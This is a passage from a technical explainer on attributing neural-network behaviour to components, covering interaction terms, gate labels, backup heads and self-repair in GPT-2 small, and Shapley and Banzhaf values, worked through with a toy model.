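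The theorem accounts for the whole change, but an auditor cannot readily use the result. Each cross-interaction belongs to a set of components, and the theorem does not determine how to divide its term among the set's members. There are also too many cross-interactions. Five components can have 26, and the Mary-and-John circuit, with its 26 heads, can have about 67 million.

These terms are sizable in practice. The removal effects of the 26 heads sum to 5.66, but removing all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Surprisingly, removing all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The larger removal lowered it by less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so this result is not an artifact of averaging.

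The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Removing them lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they appear to help, but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit is gone, so they must then have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Whether these heads help or hurt depends on whether the circuit's 26 heads are running, and a single number for each head can't represent that dependence.

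### Gates that removal and restoration recover

The AND, OR and ADDER patterns named earlier describe interactions more simply. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that removal finds every member of an AND pair and restoration finds every member of an OR pair. Chen and colleagues developed this into a method for labeling the connections in a circuit, in which each gate joins several senders to one receiver.

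They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. Where x is the sum of the heads' outputs, the receiver computes max(0, x − 1) in the AND gate and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) in the OR gate. The OR expression equals min(1, x), so it caps a sum, as the toy model's min(4, A + B) does. In the ADDER gate, the receiver outputs x, and one head outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

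| Gate | Found by removal | Found by restoration |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every sender | none, or one in a sequential search |
| OR | none, or one in a sequential search | every sender |
| ADDER | every sender | every sender |

In an OR gate, where either of two senders is enough, a sequential search finds only one sender because it leaves earlier removals in place. Removing the first sender has no effect, but removing the second then changes the output. The search order alone determines which sender is kept. Gradient approximations miss both senders because they estimate all the effects from the same run, with nothing removed.

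Using both removal and restoration distinguishes the three types of gate. Connections that only removal finds are AND connections, those that only restoration finds are OR connections, and those that both find are ADDER connections. In the toy model, removal finds C, D and E, and restoration finds A, B and E, so the rule correctly labels C and D as AND, A and B as OR, and E as ADDER. Running both searches takes roughly twice the computation of running one.

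On GPT-2 small, circuits from the combined search did more damage when removed than removal-only circuits of the same size, as one would expect if the removal-only circuits were missing OR connections. The combined-search circuits also varied less between random seeds, but they reproduced the model's behavior about as well as removal-only circuits did, so Chen and colleagues regard the benefit as mainly theoretical for now. In the Mary-and-John circuit, OR gates joined heads with the same function, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects duplicates and one that looks at the previous token.

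The labels help an analyst interpret a score of zero, but they don't determine each component's share. An analyst who knows that C and D form an AND gate must still decide how to divide the 3 between them.

### Whether real components behave like gates

The analysis assumes that components are either on or off. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which reuses the framework to study how circuits change during training, makes this explicit by giving each node a state of 1 or 0. Real components take a range of values, and partial overlap is enough to produce a wrong label. Suppose A and B were both 3 in the toy model. Removing either would lower the output by 1 and restoring either would raise it by 3. Both components would show an effect in both directions, so the rule would label them ADDER. But together they contribute 4, while their removal effects sum to 2 and their restoration effects to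 6.

Chen and colleagues tested the AND, OR and ADDER labels by removing either one or two connections that lead to the same receiver. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more than removing one. These results fit the definitions, though the single removals partly repeat the measurements that produced the labels.

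The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the restoration circuit is much smaller than the removal circuit, it leaves out ADDER connections, which are then labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the number of AND connections must equal the number of OR connections, whatever the model is doing. The proportions of the three gates also changed with the search method. One method produced nearly equal numbers of each, and another produced mostly ADDER connections. It would be unwise to treat these proportions as facts about GPT-2.

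A more basic difficulty is that the relationship between two components can depend on the state of the others. Suppose three components are each 0 at baseline and 1 on the prompt, and the score is 1 if an odd number of them are on. Removing any one lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring any one raises it from 0 to 1. The two directions agree, so INT is zero for every component and the rule labels all three ADDER. But their effects sum to 3, while the total change is 1. When the third component is off, the first two look redundant, since either alone gives 1 and both together give 0. When it is on, they look jointly necessary, because the score is 1 with both and 0 with only one.

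Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, 2026) use the same three-way function to show that a single signed number per pair can't represent a three-way effect. Some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair, and others spread the effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus one quarter. They propose reporting unique, redundant and synergistic contributions separately, which requires testing a component in many contexts. For the Mary-and-John circuit they could run every combination of the ten heads they studied, but the number of combinations doubles with each head added.

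Only some measurements on GPT-2 small fit the gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the cross-interaction between each S-inhibition head and each of the nine heads that detect repetition. All 36 values were negative, meaning that each head in a pair matters less once the other is removed, as in an AND gate.

The sign of an interaction reveals the type of gate only if one also knows whether the components help or hurt. The S-inhibition heads and the two negative name-movers don't substitute for each other, even though the interaction is positive in all eight pairs, which would mean redundancy in the gate picture. Removing one particular S-inhibition head halves the harm done by each negative name-mover, from −1.25 to −0.62 for one and from −0.83 to −0.41 for the other. The harm therefore depends on that S-inhibition head, and the interaction is positive only because less harm counts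 as a higher score.

The year task has a different mismatch. Earlier work had described the first few MLPs in GPT-2 small as a chain in which the fourth relies on the third, which should give that pair a negative cross-interaction, but it was positive, at 0.13. The second and third MLPs also overlapped. Removing them separately lowered the score by 0.37 and 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11. Apparently one component can feed another and also partly duplicate its work, which a scheme that assigns each connection a single gate cannot represent.

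Gates therefore seem more useful for warning about what a score may have missed than for describing the model. If removal and restoration give different results, there is an interaction to investigate, but the components may still interact when the results agree, as in the three-way example.

### Sufficient under patching, unnecessary under removal

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that two common experiments can disagree even when components don't interact. One, patching, copies a component's value from a donor prompt into a run on a receiver prompt. The other, a type of ablation, edits the weights to delete the component's contribution. In the paper's model, contributions add up, and the answer depends on whether the sum is above or below zero.

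If component i contributes c_i(donor) on one prompt and c_i(receiver) on the other, then

change from patching = c_i(donor) − c_i(receiver)

change from ablation = −c_i(receiver)

Neither quantity limits the other. Suppose the sum on the receiver prompt is −1, and each of two or more components contributes −0.5 to it and +1 on the donor prompt. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which brings the sum to +0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the sum at −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

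Khemais attributes the disagreement between patching and ablation to redundancy. That reading is questionable, because no component in the example takes over for another. The results differ because patching inserts the donor's value and ablation inserts zero, and only the first change is big enough to cross the threshold. If both inserted the same value, they would be the same experiment. In the toy model, by contrast, removal and restoration move between the same two values, so any gap between their scores is due to interaction. An auditor who finds that patching and ablation disagree should therefore check the baselines before concluding that the model has a backup.

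Khemais also found the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, but when Khemais edited the weights that feed the same site, the model still answered 57% of the receiver-type prompts correctly.

Components in real networks also interact, because deleting a head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer. Khemais compared the additive model's predictions with the behavior of five trained networks after 39 different ablations. The larger the measured interaction, the less often the additive model predicted the edited network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais withdrew an earlier claim, based on the first 14 ablations, that the additive model could be trusted when the interaction was below a sharp cutoff, because nine of the 39 ablations violated it.

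## Redundant and backup components

A component can score zero when removed alone, either because it does nothing or because another component compensates for its removal. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to intervene on more than one component at once.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller explains the problem with another example from Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In a case of overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw alone. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through the place where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

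A and B in the toy model are a case of overdetermination, since both are on and either would be enough. Now suppose B stays at 0 on this prompt while A is on, and rises to 4 only if someone removes A. This is a case of preemption, and Y is still 9.2. The table gives the change in Y for each component under four tests.

| Test | A, both on | B, both on | A, with B in reserve | B, in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
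| Remove it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore it alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Remove it after removing the other | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove it while holding the other at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Removing either component alone doesn't change the output in either version. When B is in reserve, two of the tests assign the whole 4 to A, the component that acted. When both are on, every test gives the pair a total of 0 or 8 instead of 4. In that case, splitting the 4 equally, as the Shapley value does, is a convention, because nothing about the run justifies giving more to A or B.

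Mueller argues that redundancy is rare with rocks but common in neural networks, where thousands of neurons in a layer act at once and engineers can often prune a model with little loss of performance. Two neurons may each push a third close to its maximum activation, so that removing one barely changes the third's activation. The two may represent different things. For example, one might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, with both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts could distinguish them.

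Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even in a search over a huge model, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then hide the more redundantly stored kinds in particular.

Mueller acknowledges that in 2024 there were known cases of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination, which leaves a gap in the argument. When several components push the output in the same direction, their contributions often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect. Mueller also writes that ordinary removal would find the preempting component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss, but if it compensates for all of it, as B does here, removal misses both.

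Preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see which others start to affect the output. A search for overdetermination has no obvious starting point. Mueller recommends restoring components as well as removing them, and searching greedily over sets of components.

### The discovery of self-repair

The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small were the first well-documented case. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output. The drop was smaller than the direct contribution for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be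 larger, since replacing a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output.

Replacing the output of one attention layer changed how later layers behaved. A later attention layer wrote more strongly towards the answer, and late MLPs that normally write against the top answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

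Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with the formula y = x + f, in which a researcher replaces x with 0. In the backup case, f is 0 while x has its normal value u, and becomes u when x changes. In the erasure case, f is always −x. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, so x has a removal effect of zero. But y is u in the backup case and 0 in the erasure case, where x never had any net effect on the output.

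In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after they removed a helpful head.

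Some of this compensation doesn't involve backup components. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalization step divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part of the compensation comes from a few neurons that partly cancel an earlier component's output and stop when that output disappears. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

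McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that had the effect or to the circuit that would have compensated for its removal. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head is irrelevant or important when the model fully compensates for its removal.

I think these are two questions with different answers, and the toy model separates them.

B was only in reserve on this prompt, so A produced all of the 4. Y would still be the same without A, which makes A's removal effect zero. An auditor can use that zero to predict what would happen if A were removed, but it would be a mistake to use it as A's share of the output.

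### Removing a component after its partner has gone

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned Mueller's suggestion for preemption into a score. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name-movers. For every other component u, the score is

growth of u = 𝓔(effect of removing u once S is gone) − 𝓔(effect of removing u from the intact model)

Here 𝓔 measures how much the removal changes the model's logits. It is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts, so the analyst doesn't have to name a right and a wrong answer.

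In the toy model, we can measure effects by the drop in Y instead of 𝓔. If S is {A}, B's effect grows from 0 to 4. If S is {D}, C's effect shrinks from 3 to 0, because C does nothing without D. E's effect stays at 2.2 whatever S contains. The signed change in u's effect equals the sum of all its cross-interactions with members of S, so the method gives their total without measuring each one. In GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 passes over the prompts in addition to the unmodified run.

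In both versions of the toy model, the score is positive for B given A and for A given B, so it can be used to identify the two as partners but not to tell which of them acted.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible without the extra removal. Their example is a model whose output is

base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where w is a push towards the answer, and q is 1 while the primary set runs and 0 once it is gone. The backup b has an activation of 1. So does another component, n, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. In the intact model q is 1, which multiplies b by zero. Both b and n then have the same activation, a removal effect of zero and a gradient of zero, so any score computed from these three quantities must treat them alike. Once q is 0, removing b loses the whole of w, while removing n still changes nothing.

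The proof covers only information about one component at a time in the intact model. Restoring b from the baseline would raise the output by w, so a search that combines removal with restoration, like Chen and colleagues', would find b. It would still miss a backup like the reserve version of B, whose actual value is 0.

Gong and colleagues used the Mary-and-John task for the test on real heads, with zero as the baseline. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one.

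| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks roughly additive by itself, and the redundancy appears only when both groups are removed. Random sets of the same size were approximately additive.

Removing the name-movers deletes a direct contribution of 2.52. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads then rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. That of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name-movers, rises from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. The backup heads therefore supply only about half of the compensation.

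Gong and colleagues then ranked all 141 remaining heads by growth and checked where the eight backups fell. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Growth reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for a gradient method, the best of the standard attribution scores from the intact model, and 0.758 for effects measured only after the removal. The ranking was less accurate at the top, where four of the first eight heads were backups.

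The result depends on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random triples of heads, the researchers picked the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Removing those triples gave an AUC of about 0.40.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name-movers, so testing against their list is somewhat circular and favors a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five reserve heads from attention patterns and other properties of the intact model. On this list, growth scored 0.983 and single removal scored 0.444.

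However, other measurements of the intact model also identify these backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name-movers gives an AUC of 0.93 on the original eight, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96. A backup that is perfectly hidden in the intact model is still possible in theory.

To check that the top eight heads account for the repair, the researchers removed the name-movers and froze those eight at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing them lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Adding the eight to the name-mover circuit also made the circuit more complete. The gap between the circuit's response to losing the name-movers and the full model's response fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

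The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of primary set and three prompt templates, growth correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing heads selected by growth did more damage than removing random ones. Selecting heads with a gradient baseline worked slightly better on average, causing 6.86 times the random damage, compared with 6.70 times for growth.

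### How much redundancy a joint drop reveals

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger gap between the effects of separate and joint removal. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, to sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. "Gradient bloats" are components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by removal effect. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

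Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. That figure is the joint drop divided by the average drop for one head, but the natural prediction for a group is the sum of the separate drops. The paper doesn't state how many heads each joint removal included, but its counts by layer give 35 such heads across ten trained models, or about 3.5 per model. If each joint removal included that many, the separate drops would sum to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times the prediction.

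Even a factor of four doesn't establish that the heads back each other up. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right, and a yes-or-no score can hide several small losses until together they cross a threshold. Unlike Gong and colleagues, Ye also made no comparison with random sets of the same size. The results varied widely between models. In one model, removing the heads together lowered accuracy by 14 points, compared with an average of 9 for removing a single head. In another, removing them together lowered accuracy by 73 points, although single removals had slightly improved it.

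Ye presents the results as a failure of gradient attribution, but the study didn't test the gradient methods that researchers use to divide an output. Its gradient score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those weights. The score has no sign and doesn't compare the component's actual output with a baseline. Its rank correlation with removal effects was 0.72 when the models reversed lists and 0.27 when they sorted them, which is a reason not to prune a model by weight gradients.

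### Holding the backup still

A researcher can prevent the backup from responding instead of removing it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from the philosophy of actual causation, which McGrath and colleagues had suggested for assigning responsibility. In the preemption story, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause after all.

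A component held at its actual value for this purpose is a witness. For a set of components M and a set of witnesses W located later in the model,

witness-based removal effect of M = Y(intact) − Y(M at baseline, W at actual values)

In GPT-2 small, the backup name-movers have an ordinary removal effect of 0.74, and the name-movers have one of only 0.14. Measured with witnesses, the effect is 1.16 for the name-movers and 0.60 for the backups, which fits the name-movers' larger direct contribution in the intact model.

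Witnesses also block effects unrelated to backups. In the toy model, U affects Y only through C and E. If both are witnesses, removing U doesn't change Y, so U's score is zero. When every later component is held fixed, a component's score includes only the effect of what it writes directly to the output. Witnesses also don't help with overdetermination. If B is held at 4, A's score is zero, and the effect appears only if M contains both A and B.

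Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many choices of both M and W. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing. Each head has a trainable weight that determines how likely it is to be in the next set. At each step, the program draws several sets, replaces the values of the heads in each set with those from an altered prompt, and raises the weights of heads whose sets damage the score most. The sets start large, to catch joint effects, and shrink as training continues. The method produces a ranking of heads, but the numbers used to rank them don't sum to the total change.

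The researchers tested it on five tasks in each of three models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, "kill" is the share of the total change that disappears when the top-ranked heads are removed. Faithfulness is the share that remains when only those heads are kept. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. All three are averaged over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

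| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Removal effects, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improves on removing heads one at a time, the method it was meant to correct. It does better when tuned, but those figures come from picking the best configuration for each task and measure. Its clearer advantage is speed in large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, while removing every head in turn took 97 minutes.

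Witnesses contributed little to these results, and none of the three default settings uses them. Holding all eligible witnesses in place lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised net but lowered the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but did not investigate this. Blocked indirect effects, like U's, may also contribute. Training on shrinking sets, however, beat training on single heads on every measure and model.

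Redundancy may matter less for ranking heads than for measuring how much each one contributed. Rushing and Nanda explain that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose much of its measured effect to self-repair and still rank near the top.

### Counterweights that were pushing all along

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components already push against the primary component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and that removing the primary merely releases them. They do not wait for a failure and then switch on, although the word "backup" suggests that they do.

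They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core. Instead of simply removing the core, they set it to a series of values and expressed each value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

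Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the original and partner statements, and Δ is the partner activation minus the original one. The dose is +1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the core has the partner activation.

At each dose they measured the contribution of other components later in the model, mostly neurons and directions in the weights. They did this by swapping in the component's value from the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recording the drop in the verdict's margin. The contributions followed an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

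E(λ) = own + γ·λ

A component with a negative γ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had selected directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

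They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that switched on suddenly would have fitted less well, but other smooth curves might have fitted as well, since the new doses lie between the old ones. Beyond −1 the responses level off and the law no longer holds. The size of γ also correlated with how closely a component's read weights align with the core's write weights, which supports the claim that the coupling exists before anyone intervenes.

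The law suggests that self-repair looks so noisy partly because the same ablation is strong on some prompts and weak on others. Setting the core to zero gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which varies between pairs of statements.

It also affects which component gets credit. Suppose the toy model also has a component W that always writes −0.5·E, which is −1.1 on this prompt. W only lowers the score, so its share should be −1.1 and E's should be 2.2. But removing E now lowers Y by 1.1 instead of 2.2, because W's −1.1 disappears as well. Someone looking for self-repair might credit W with repairing half the damage, because its contribution rises from −1.1 to 0.

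Removal effects are wrong in a different way because they count W's opposition twice, once as a reduction in E's effect and once as W's own effect. They give 1.1 to E and −1.1 to W, which sum to zero, although the two together add 1.1 to Y.

It is less clear whether the backups in GPT-2 small are counterweights of this sort. Ahmad and colleagues could reach ten heads of the Mary-and-John circuit with their intervention. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' data are consistent with this. When they weakened the name-movers in four equal steps, the average loss from also removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups also contribute 0.57 directly in the intact model, so "dormant" overstates their inactivity.

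But a negative slope doesn't imply a negative contribution. Removing the eight backups lowers the score by 0.30 while the name-movers are running and by 1.02 after the name-movers are removed. The backups help in both conditions, so they deserve positive credit, unlike W. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by removing the suspected component after the primary one. If the score falls again, the component was supplying part of the effect. If the score doesn't change, the component had only stopped opposing the effect.

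## The Shapley value and other averages over combinations of components

In the toy model, A adds 4 to the score if B is off and nothing if B is on. Measuring A in only one of these cases misses its effect in the other, so several schemes measure a component's effect with many different combinations of the other components turned on and average the results. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its participants.

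### From coalitions to shares

Shapley's theory describes a game in which any group of players, or coalition, can achieve something on its own. A function v gives the amount, which is zero for the empty coalition. To apply the theory to a network, one treats the components as players and sets

v(S) = Y(S) − Y(∅)

where Y(S), as before, is the score with the components in S at their actual values and all the others at baseline. In the toy model, the coalition {A, C} is worth 4, {C, D, E} is worth 5.2, and the full set is worth the total change of 9.2.

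Now start from the baseline and switch the components on one at a time, recording how much each one adds. The amounts depend on the order. The Shapley value of component i, written φᵢ, is the average of what it adds over all n! orders of the n components. (Each order is a path from the baseline to the actual values, which connects the Shapley value to the path-based schemes.) What i adds depends only on which components came before it, so the orders can be grouped by that earlier set S:

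φᵢ = sum, over every set S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of components in S. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to divide credit among cooperating language models, explains the fraction as the share of orders in which all of S comes before i and everything else comes after.

Suppose the order is C, A, E, B, D. C adds nothing because D is still off, A adds 4, E adds 2.2, B adds nothing because A has already reached the ceiling, and D adds 3. These amounts sum to 9.2, as they would in any other order. Each amount is the score after a step minus the score before it, so every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, leaving Y(N) − Y(∅). Since the amounts sum to this total change in every order, their averages do too, so the Shapley value is complete.

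A adds 4 only in the half of all orders where it comes before B, so its share is 2, and B's is the same. C adds 3 only in the half where it follows D, so C and D get 1.5 each. E always adds 2.2, so its share is 2.2. The five shares sum to 9.2.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, listed in *TopoSHAP* (2026):

- Efficiency, or completeness: the shares sum to v(N).
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
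- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares for those two.

Removal and restoration effects already satisfy the last three, so the averaging adds completeness. Linearity is useful in practice. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, give the example of hospitals that use the same model but can't share patient data. Each hospital can compute the shares on its own cases, and anyone can then add them up. Linearity doesn't cover nonlinear conversions, though, so the shares of a logit difference don't determine the shares of a probability.

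### Interaction terms, split equally

A second calculation gives the same shares and makes it clearer what happens to the interactions. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) writes the value of a coalition as a sum of terms, one for each set of components inside it. Economists call the term for a set T its Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. It is the part of T's value that its smaller subsets don't account for:

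d(T) = v(T) − sum of d(R) over every smaller, non-empty set R inside T

In the toy model, A and B have dividends of 4 each. Together they are worth 4, so the dividend of {A, B} is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. C and D are worth nothing alone and 3 together, so {C, D} has a dividend of 3. E has a dividend of 2.2, and every other dividend is zero. The dividends sum to 4 + 4 − 4 + 3 + 2.2 = 9.2.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. A gets 4 + (−4)/2 = 2, and C gets 0 + 3/2 = 1.5. The split is equal because a set's dividend enters the score when its last member is switched on, and each member is last equally often across all orderings.

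Dividends also show why no other rule satisfies the four axioms. A game with a single dividend is worth d(T) if all of T is present and zero otherwise. The null-player axiom gives zero to every component outside T, symmetry gives the members of T equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to sum to d(T). Every game is a sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in every game.

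The errors of the one-at-a-time scores are simple to describe in terms of dividends. The table shows how much of a set's dividend each of its k members receives.

| Scheme | Each member's part of the dividend | Sum of shares in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration effect | all of it if k = 1, otherwise none | 10.2 |
| Removal effect | all of it | 8.2 |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 9.2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(k−1) | 9.2 |

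Removal effects count a pair's dividend twice and a triple's three times, while restoration effects leave both out.

Dividends can also describe the three-component function that the gate labels could not, where the score is 1 if an odd number of components are on and 0 otherwise. Each component alone has a dividend of 1, each pair has −2, and the triple has 4. A component's removal effect is 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1, so the three removal effects sum to 3. Its Shapley value is 1 − 1 − 1 + 4/3 = 1/3, so the three Shapley values sum to the total change of 1.

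### When removal effects are Shapley values

A removal effect is what a component adds when it comes last. Each component is last in one out of every n orders, so

φᵢ = (1/n) × removal effect of i + the part from orders in which i is not last

For C, removal contributes 3/5 = 0.6 and the other orders contribute 0.9.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use this split to argue that removal effects can't be Shapley values for any game in which the second part is nonzero for some component. The argument has a gap, because the second part for E is 1.76, yet its removal effect and Shapley value are both 2.2. The two measures agree for every component if no components interact, and they can also agree if the interactions cancel.

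The paper's main positive result concerns attention flow, a case without interactions. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and measures how much can pass through each token. Blocking a token in a given layer lowers the total flow by the same amount whatever else is blocked, so the effect of removing the token equals its Shapley value.

The conclusion holds outside such degenerate cases. By completeness, Shapley values sum to the total change, so removal effects that don't sum to it can't be Shapley values. This rules out the removal effects in both the toy model and the Mary-and-John circuit.

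### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a component's contribution over all coalitions of the other components, weighting each coalition equally. The Shapley value instead weights each coalition size equally. With many components, most coalitions contain about half of them, so coalitions of about that size dominate the Banzhaf average.

In the toy model, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical because no interaction involves more than two components. They differ if three components are redundant and any one of them is enough to produce the full 4. A component then gets Shapley credit only when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so each gets 4/3 and the shares sum to 4. For the Banzhaf value, the other two components can form four coalitions, and the component adds 4 to the empty one and nothing to the rest. Its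 value is therefore 1, and the three shares sum to 3. With ten redundant components, the Banzhaf shares would sum to less than 0.08.

The Banzhaf shares can also sum to more than the total change. With the yes-or-no score, the unwanted answer appears if any two of {A, B}, {C, D} and E are present. Adding any one of the three changes the outcome for two of the four coalitions of the other two, so each gets a share of one half. The shares sum to 1.5, but the total change is 1. Rescaling them would restore completeness but break linearity, because each score would need its own scaling factor.

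So the Banzhaf value is a poor choice for stating percentages, but it is easier to estimate. Each run with a random half of the components ablated gives information about all of them, and a linear regression on such runs estimates their Banzhaf values directly.

### Estimating shares from samples

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating all 2^n coalitions of n components, which means 32 for the toy model but about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the components and average what each component adds, which takes about n runs of the model per order.

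The error depends on how strongly components interact. E adds 2.2 in every order, so one order is enough. A adds either 4 or 0, depending on the order, so its estimate is typically off by about 0.2 after 100 orders. Halving that error takes 400 orders.

Checking completeness doesn't show whether enough orders were sampled, because the amounts sum to the total change within each order. If the only order sampled is C, A, E, B, D, the estimated shares are 4 for A, 0 for B, 0 for C, 3 for D and 2.2 for E. They sum to the total change of 9.2, but only E's share is correct.

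Sampling takes a lot of computation for large models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated shares for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each token through two of eight subnetworks, called experts, in every layer. Sampling 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one GPU. The shares, computed on simple arithmetic, also predicted which experts mattered for grade-school word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy on these problems by 14%, from about 65%, while removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

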